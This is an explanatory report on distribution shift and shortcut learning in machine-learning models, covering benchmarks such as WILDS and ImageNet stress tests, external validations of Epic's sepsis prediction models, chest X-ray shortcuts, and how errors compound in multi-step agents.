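Researchers have built a real version of this example, called Colored MNIST, by tinting handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods were accurate where the link between colour and label held and did poorly where it was reversed.

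In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut passes the held-out test. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned location instead of shape.

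Shape, location and even the number of white pixels all predicted the label in the training images, so a model could classify them correctly by location alone. A convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have used location. A model's design therefore helps determine which of several equally successful rules it learns.

Collecting more data of the same kind rarely removes a shortcut, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities. Cows usually stand on grass, so more photographs of cows will mostly show grass too. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognize cows on a beach, and a language model whose accuracy on an argument comprehension test fell to chance once researchers removed cue words such as "not".

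Colour was the better predictor in the worked example, but networks can rely on shortcuts even when the intended feature is perfectly reliable and easy to learn. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) traces this to two effects in linear classifiers. The geometric effect is that using the background for most images and fitting the few exceptions separately can take smaller weights than using the intended feature for every image. The statistical effect is that when most examples follow the shortcut, gradient descent gives it weight early and takes very long to remove it.

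### Identically trained models that fail differently

Models trained in exactly the same way often fail in different ways. A shortcut that is the best predictor in the training data doesn't explain these differences, because every well-trained model should rely on it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute them to underspecification, which means that training can return many models with equally good test scores and nothing in the procedure chooses between them.

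The simplest example is a standard epidemic model. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first and less than 5% in the second.

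D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already trained on 300 million images. They stress-tested all the copies on data that included heavily distorted photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses.

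| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much as on the ordinary test, and a copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on any of the distortions. But the seed explains only a small part of the lost accuracy. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, and no copy came close to avoiding that loss. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that vision models usually beat people on undistorted images and that their accuracy falls as distortion increases, broadly as human accuracy does.

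Underspecification matters more when copies of a model look acceptable on average. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to identify whom pronouns refer to. All of them were right 96.0% to 96.5% of the time, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease also differed more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test (p = 0.007).

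Because of this variation, some of the equally good models may suit the new setting better than others. Developers can train several copies with different seeds and use labeled cases from that setting to choose among them. This won't help if all the copies learn the same shortcut.

### Losses on real shifts

Tinted digits and pixelated photographs are easy to control but may not resemble the changes that occur in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten data sets with shifts from real applications. In some, the test cases come from hospitals, cameras or users absent from the training data. In others, the same groups appear in the training and test data, and the model is scored on the group where it does worst. The table lists six of the data sets.

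| Task | Change | Score without shift | Score with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumors in tissue (Camelyon17) | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Find wheat heads in photographs (GlobalWheat) | New regions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classify land use from satellites (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detect toxic comments (CivilComments) | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
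| Predict star ratings (Amazon) | New users, 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Complete code (Py150) | New projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Part of such a loss could occur because the new cases are harder for any model, as with the rebuilt ImageNet. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. Koh and colleagues controlled for this where they could. For wheat and satellite images, they took the score without shift from a second model, trained partly on data from the new setting and tested on the same kind of images as the first. The second model scored higher, so the difficulty of the images doesn't explain the whole loss. The tumor comparison lacks this control, so some of its 23-point loss could be due to harder slides.

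WILDS includes only data sets on which the shift caused a large drop in performance, so it does not show how often real shifts do harm. Its creators left out others they had examined where the shift caused no appreciable drop, including road scenes from different locations and restaurant and shop reviews from different users.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

A developer choosing between models needs to know whether the one that is more accurate on data from the original source will also be more accurate on changed data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large networks, and measured their accuracy on both kinds of data. They plotted the two accuracies against each other after transforming each with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the models often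 fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation between models on one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 and 98.4% on the satellite images in WILDS.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is Φ(s), where s is the strength of the signal it uses divided by the noise. If a shift multiplies every classifier's signal by α and its noise by γ, then

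$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before})$$

With α/γ = 0.7, one classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5% and another's falls from 80% to 72%, so their ranking stays the same. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues doesn't predict this pattern. It limits how much a classifier's error can differ between the original and changed data, but allows any difference within that limit.

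The line should fail when a shift damages some models' features more than others'. Miller and colleagues found this on the tumor data, where models that were right about 95% of the time at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new one. The line also explained only 44% of the variation when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

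Models with higher accuracy on the original data sometimes have lower accuracy on changed data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of tumor-detection networks for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy at the original hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The differences at the original hospitals were small, but the trend became obvious when they used a training method that forces classifiers to rely on different features from one another. They found the same pattern, to varying degrees, on four of five other data sets, including Waterbirds, where the background acts as a shortcut.

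Earlier studies could easily have missed this downward trend, which disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled all their networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes. Early stopping based on the ordinary validation score would also have excluded the versions that did best after the shift.

A reversal, in which better models do worse after a shift, can also affect only some examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for such examples and checked the results on models not used in the search. Across models, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after the shift was 0.86 on chest X-rays from a new source, but −0.60 on a subset with 77% of those X-rays. For PACS, which tests object recognition on sketches, the largest subset with a clear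 reversal had only 6% of the images.

The search picks examples that produce a reversal, so its results need to be compared with those from other subsets. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified examples had almost none, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. However, a correlation doesn't measure how many points of accuracy models gain or lose. If better models lose one point on 77% of the cases and gain 20 on the rest, the correlation on that 77% can be strongly negative even though the loss is small.

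*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most benchmarks with a clear line between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on changed data never change a shortcut enough to do harm, so they can't test whether models depend on it. In the worked example, if colour's agreement with the label fell only from 95% to 93%, the colour model would still beat the shape model. A developer could then conclude that ordinary accuracy is a safe guide, and be badly wrong when the link between colour and the label reverses.

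### How much the remedies help

Training on more data from the original source improves accuracy both before and after a shift. Miller and colleagues found that the extra data moves a model along the line relating these two accuracies but doesn't change the line, so the model still loses as much accuracy in the shift as any other model that was equally accurate before it.

Adding training data in which the shortcut fails can help more. In the worked example, once about 6% of the training images come from the reversed setting, colour becomes less reliable than shape, and the most accurate rule uses shape. In a similar test, the Colored MNIST study found that adding a training set with a slightly weaker link between colour and label left accuracy very uneven across settings, while adding one with a reversed link brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

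Koh and colleagues found that including labeled examples from the new setting in training raised the score on real data by 14 points for wheat images and 16 points for satellite images. These gains are large, but they require collecting and labeling data from the place where the model will work, which developers often want to avoid.

When few labeled examples from the new source are available, developers can give them extra weight. Ben-David and colleagues give weight α to the error on the new source and 1 − α to the error on the old one. The penalty for using old data is (1 − α)(½d + λ), which shrinks as α grows, but a large α also makes the model depend heavily on the few new examples. On product reviews, intermediate weights worked better than training on either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

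Under pure label shift, the correct weight for each class is its new frequency divided by its old one. If spam rises from 30% to 60% of mail, each spam email in the training data should count double and each legitimate one 4/7 as much. Reweighting can't add kinds of email that the training data lacks, and it doesn't correct labels that concept shift has made outdated.

Other methods change the goal of training. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss instead of the average loss. CORAL penalizes differences between the features a network computes for different hospitals or cameras. IRM penalizes features that would need a different final classifier for each hospital or camera. Koh and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training on the shifted test sets. The animal-photograph scores are macro F1, which combines missed and false detections and counts every species equally. The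 other scores are accuracies, as in the table above.

| Data set | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Tumors | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Satellite images | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Animal photographs | 31.0% | 32.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |

On toxic comments, where the groups are known and all appear in training, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 14 points. That group was still 22 points below the overall average for ordinary training. On the other datasets, the methods helped little or not at all, and sometimes made results considerably worse. The tumor results varied by six to eight points between runs, so the differences between methods on that dataset could be due to chance.

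Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, similarly found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the special methods on seven other data sets. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since developers wouldn't have the labels needed to tune on the shifted test set. These comparisons may be unfair to the special methods, though. If most benchmarks don't change the harmful shortcuts, methods designed to remove them have little chance to show a benefit.

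### Whether large-scale pretraining narrows the gap

Pretraining on large, varied collections has produced some of the largest gains. BiT was 26 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and 36 points more accurate on pixelated images, compared with 10 points on the ordinary test. BiT is also a larger network, so the extra data may not be the only cause of these gains.

The benefit of pretraining depends on the task. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy on satellite images before and after the shift, but pretrained models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies as models trained from scratch. On animal photographs from new cameras, the pretrained models followed a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera angles, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead.

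A pretrained model may also have already seen the kind of data that is supposed to be new to it. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web, performed unusually well on drawings and other test images that ImageNet models did poorly on. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes retraining CLIP without the images most similar to the test images. Its performance barely dropped, so copies of the test images in the training data weren't the main reason it did well.

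But that training set still contained many other drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) used a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and built a training set of 57 million photographs. CLIP models trained only on these photographs did much worse on renditions. So CLIP could recognize drawings it had never seen, but only because it had trained on other drawings. The test drawings differed much less from CLIP's training data than from ImageNet.

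The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard protocol requires an unseen test setting but has no explicit rule about pretrained weights, which may already carry information about that setting. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with ClimaX, a model pretrained on simulations of past climate. The test data came from the same family of climate simulators, so the researchers excluded all future scenarios from fine-tuning to make the model extrapolate.

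*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports tests of nine pretrained models on three tabular data sets with real shifts. All nine lost accuracy. The models pretrained on real tables were the most accurate after the shift, but they lost about as much accuracy as those pretrained on artificial data, so their advantage came from fitting the original source better.

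Small changes in the form of an input can lower a language model's accuracy, even though models have seen so much text that few inputs are entirely new to them. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports accuracy on several tasks before and after such changes. Rephrasing the template of a simple sentence-completion task lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%, and typing errors in a task about prices lowered it from 96% to 80%. Longer inputs in another task lowered accuracy by only one point. The model scored 65% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which is weak by current standards, so these figures don't apply to the leading models of 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when users' goals or ways of interacting with it change.

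## Field studies of prediction models in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on deployment error because they eventually learn what happened to most patients. Their electronic records show which patients later developed an infection, moved to intensive care or died, whereas nobody labels the mail that reaches a spam filter. The records also hold the scores that a prediction model gave those patients beforehand, so outside researchers can check a vendor's figures by comparing scores with outcomes. When hundreds of hospitals use the same model, researchers can repeat the check on very different patients.

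Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the score at which a hospital chooses to raise an alert.

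### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a leading US vendor of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic had developed the model on data from three health care organizations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

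*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It caught just 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the cases where an alert could have helped most.

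Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation, analysis and tuning that hospitals need to do before deployment, and that other research had found different results. A better alert threshold could not have raised the AUROC, though, because raising it requires changing how the model ranks patients, which means retraining or otherwise changing the model.

Later studies confirmed the low figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies with 922,754 hospital stays and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Two of the three studies used Michigan data from overlapping periods, so the total counts some stays twice. The third study covered nine other hospitals, which had both the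 highest and the lowest results.

In those nine hospitals, the model did worst where sepsis was most common. Its AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 in the two where 4% to 5% did. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

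### A model that followed the doctors

The way Epic defined sepsis is also part of the explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so it predicts such a label well but gives the doctor no new information. Karandeep Singh, an author of the Michigan study, told Stat News, according to Tech Brew, that the model was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

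*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much late predictions affected the model's measured performance. It calculated performance three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, each time leaving out more of the late predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
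| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Before those orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was 0 minutes and only 7.6% of alerts were correct.

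Some of the drop occurs because early prediction is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The reliance on doctors' orders therefore probably explains only part of Epic's loss.

The results in the table are also harder to compare with Epic's figures because, on the same patients, the choice of which predictions to count changed the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.87. That difference is bigger than the one between the best and worst hospitals. According to the University of Michigan article, Singh thinks Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis and its timing differently. A vendor's score can therefore differ from an outsider's without any overfitting or distribution shift, because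 the two may have measured different things.

### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of seven Epic models in all. The table shows the five with more than one study.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC from outside studies | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
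| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration index, which predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death, nearly matched Epic's figure. But its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in one study, so the average would have been misleading for some of them. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, 2023), which is not among the pooled studies, found that the index had only a modest ability to predict deterioration and performed unevenly across demographic groups.

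The shortfall for the end-of-life model partly reflects which patients were studied. Two of the three studies included only cancer patients and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. Ranking people who are all gravely ill is harder than separating them from healthy people. The third study, with 215,731 adults aged 65 or older, found 0.82, closer to Epic's 0.89 but still below it. The pooled figure gives the small studies almost as much weight as the large one because the results differ by far more than chance would explain.

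Patel and colleagues mention overfitting, differences between patients and changes over time as possible reasons for the shortfalls. Their data can't separate these causes. Separating them would require measuring each model's error on its training data and on held-out cases from the original hospitals, in the same way as at the new hospitals.

Models from other vendors and researchers can lose performance too. In *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review of AI for sepsis, Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.97 for the early-warning system TREWS in internal validation and 0.88 in a prospective study at five hospitals. They conclude that early-warning models often lack external validation and that their clinical effect is still largely uncertain.

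### Version 2, retrained at each site

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and its developers trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 health care organizations still used version 1.

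Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned version 2 of the model to their own data. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flags, was 60%. Its specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raises no alert.

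| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and its result at the best site was well above its pooled figure of 0.65. The change to version 2 therefore explains only part of the difference between 0.65 and the figures in the table. This study used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency visits, many by patients who soon went home and were easy to rank as low-risk.

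Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much a model's measured performance depends on the mix of patients. They tested a locally trained version 2 of the sepsis model on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital system and found an AUROC of 0.89. Two-thirds of those encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75.

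Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body fluid culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. For Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they stopped counting predictions at the first antibiotic or blood culture order, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate test.

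The 60% sensitivity also somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out cases in which sepsis began before one was available. These made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model flagged about 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

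None of the four systems ran an untuned copy for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much the tuning helped. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the untuned version at three hospitals near Boston, which is in the middle of the range for the tuned versions. But the patients there differed from those at the other sites, and a fair test would run both versions on the same patients.

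### Why most alerts are false

Even a model that ranks patients well can raise mostly false alerts when the condition is rare. If a share π of patients has sepsis, the share of flagged patients who have it is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

At Michigan, 410 of every 10,000 patients in the study had sepsis, and the model flagged 60% of them, or 246. It also flagged 17% of the other 9,590, which is 1,630 false alerts, so 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis. At a hospital where 1.8% of patients have sepsis, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 108 true cases and 1,669 false ones per 10,000 patients. The share of correct alerts would fall to about 6%, while the AUROC would stay the same. This is pure label shift, as with the spam filter that receives less spam.

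MetroHealth's sepsis rate was only 1.8%, but 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis because the model's specificity was 96%. At Michigan, the same specificity would have raised the share of correct alerts from 13% to 39%. When nearly all patients are free of the disease, a few percentage points of specificity can greatly change the share of alerts that are correct.

Copying another hospital's threshold can do as much harm as copying its model. Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of cases, while Michigan needed 14. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have had fewer false alerts but missed more than 40% of cases.

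These percentages count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance both by patient and by prediction. Of the patients flagged, 14.5% had sepsis. When they judged predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% of alerts were correct, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUROC to 0.53. This setting is meant to spare the staff unnecessary alerts, but an early false alert can silence a later correct one.

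### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

Image models can learn a shortcut from where a picture was taken, much as the first sepsis model learned one from doctors' behavior. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out X-rays from those sources and 0.82 on an outside test set from Indiana University.

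About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the other two sources, and networks could identify an X-ray's source almost perfectly. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports that a rule using only each hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The AUROC was this high because about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of those without it did. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above all the others, and breaks ties at random, has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86.

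The researchers then varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. The more the rates differed between hospitals, the more the networks relied on the difference, and the worse they generalized to outside data. Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. If intensive care uses a different scanner from the outpatient clinic, a network can learn to recognize the scanner and use it to predict disease.

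Many developers repeated this mistake during the COVID-19 pandemic by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that the resulting systems relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed at new hospitals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives patient positioning and text annotations as examples of such features. It also cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models.

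Careful data collection can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect whether specific image properties, such as sharpness or contrast, revealed the COVID-19 label. Both did in COVIDx, an early public data set assembled by computer scientists. The networks found no such shortcuts in three data sets curated by medical professionals, although they could only find the kinds they were built to detect.

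Testing a model at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut because, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, the shortcut may also work there. For example, if staff at both hospitals use a portable X-ray machine for their sickest patients, a model that recognizes the machine will do well at both until one of them changes its routine.

### An accurate model in Thai clinics

A model can also fail in use because its inputs differ from those its developers tested. In 2020, Beede and colleagues at Google studied 11 clinics in Thailand that used a system to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In earlier tests, the system had been about as accurate as specialists.

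Nurses in the clinics often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. The system did not grade images below a certain quality, and it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images the clinics submitted in the first six months. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip and a day off work. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

A test that uses only gradable images can't measure the loss from rejected images. If a system rejects 21% of the images it receives and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 75% of all the images it receives. Rejecting a blurred image is safer than guessing, so lowering the quality standard would also have been risky. Better lighting and a different routine for unclear images could help without changing the model.

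### Decay over time

A model's performance can also change at its original hospital as treatments, patients and recording habits change. Patel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which performance declined over time, but the size and speed of the decline vary.

Dutta and colleagues trained their copy of version 2 on records from January to May 2023 and tested it, unchanged, from March to August 2024. Its weekly AUROC stayed stable. The model was still working well more than a year after its training data ended, but the test lasted less than six months and covered no major change such as a pandemic.

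Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 X-ray model whose apparent decay could be partly due to an unusually favorable first split between training and test data. The model had an AUROC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran until January 2022, but the two sets overlapped by almost a year. When the researchers divided the first set into training and test data in 200 new ways, performance varied considerably.

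### Testing a model on site

Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals run a model silently before using it, scoring patients without showing the results to staff. The hospital can then set the alert threshold using data from its own patients, decide whether the number of false alerts is tolerable, and retrain the model if necessary. The hospital also needs to repeat the test later, since a good result applies only to the period tested.

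Such a test takes a lot of data when the condition is rare. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases. If 1.8% of encounters involve sepsis, it needs more than 20,000 encounters. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining version 2. A hospital with 10,000 encounters a year would need three and a half years to collect that many, and by then the oldest records might no longer reflect its practice. Smaller hospitals could pool their records with similar ones, but the model might then learn to tell the hospitals apart.

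### Limits of the hospital evidence

Hospital records contain the outcomes, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a case. Papareddy and colleagues note that sepsis has no single gold-standard definition. Dutta and colleagues tested one model on the same patients under three common definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Differences of this size between two studies may therefore come from their definitions rather than their models.

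The definitions may also place the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, version 2 alerted a median of 1.9 hours before that onset. If the survey's cases are typical, many of those alerts came hours after doctors would have wanted to start treatment.

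Once staff see the alerts, treatment can change the outcome the model predicts. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the criteria and the useful alert is counted as false. An alert can also help turn a patient into a recorded case, because Sepsis-3 identifies infections partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics, and the alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after version 2 replaced version 1, which suggests that any such errors were small or offset each other. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently.

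The AUROC also doesn't measure whether patients benefit. MetroHealth reported a randomized study of a sepsis early-warning system that alerted both physicians and pharmacists in its emergency department. Patients whose alerts were visible received antibiotics significantly faster than those whose alerts were hidden. Because the benefit depends on what staff do with the alerts, an accurate model can be useless if nobody acts on them, and a model with many false alerts can still help if staff can check them efficiently.

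The published studies may not be representative either. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavorable results, and their own review excluded studies that didn't report an AUROC, so the true averages could be lower than the pooled ones. The bias could also run the other way, since the failure of a widely used product makes a more interesting paper than a result that confirms the developer's claims. But selective publication of hospitals' results can't easily explain why version 1 ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in the same network, because a single study covered them all.

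## Agents in real work and unfamiliar settings

A sepsis model produces a score, and hospital staff decide what to do with it. An agent takes many actions in a row, such as editing files, sending emails or moving a character through a game, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Outside its training conditions, an agent can fail by losing its skill, for example by getting a game character stuck on an unfamiliar obstacle. It can also keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal, for example by steering the character past every obstacle to the wrong place.

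### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 97% right does so only 5% of the time. The two agents would differ by only two points on a test of single steps, but the first finishes nearly eight times as many of these long tasks.

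By the same formula, the length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person ten hours would complete 80% of those that take about 3.2 hours and 99% of those that take about nine minutes.

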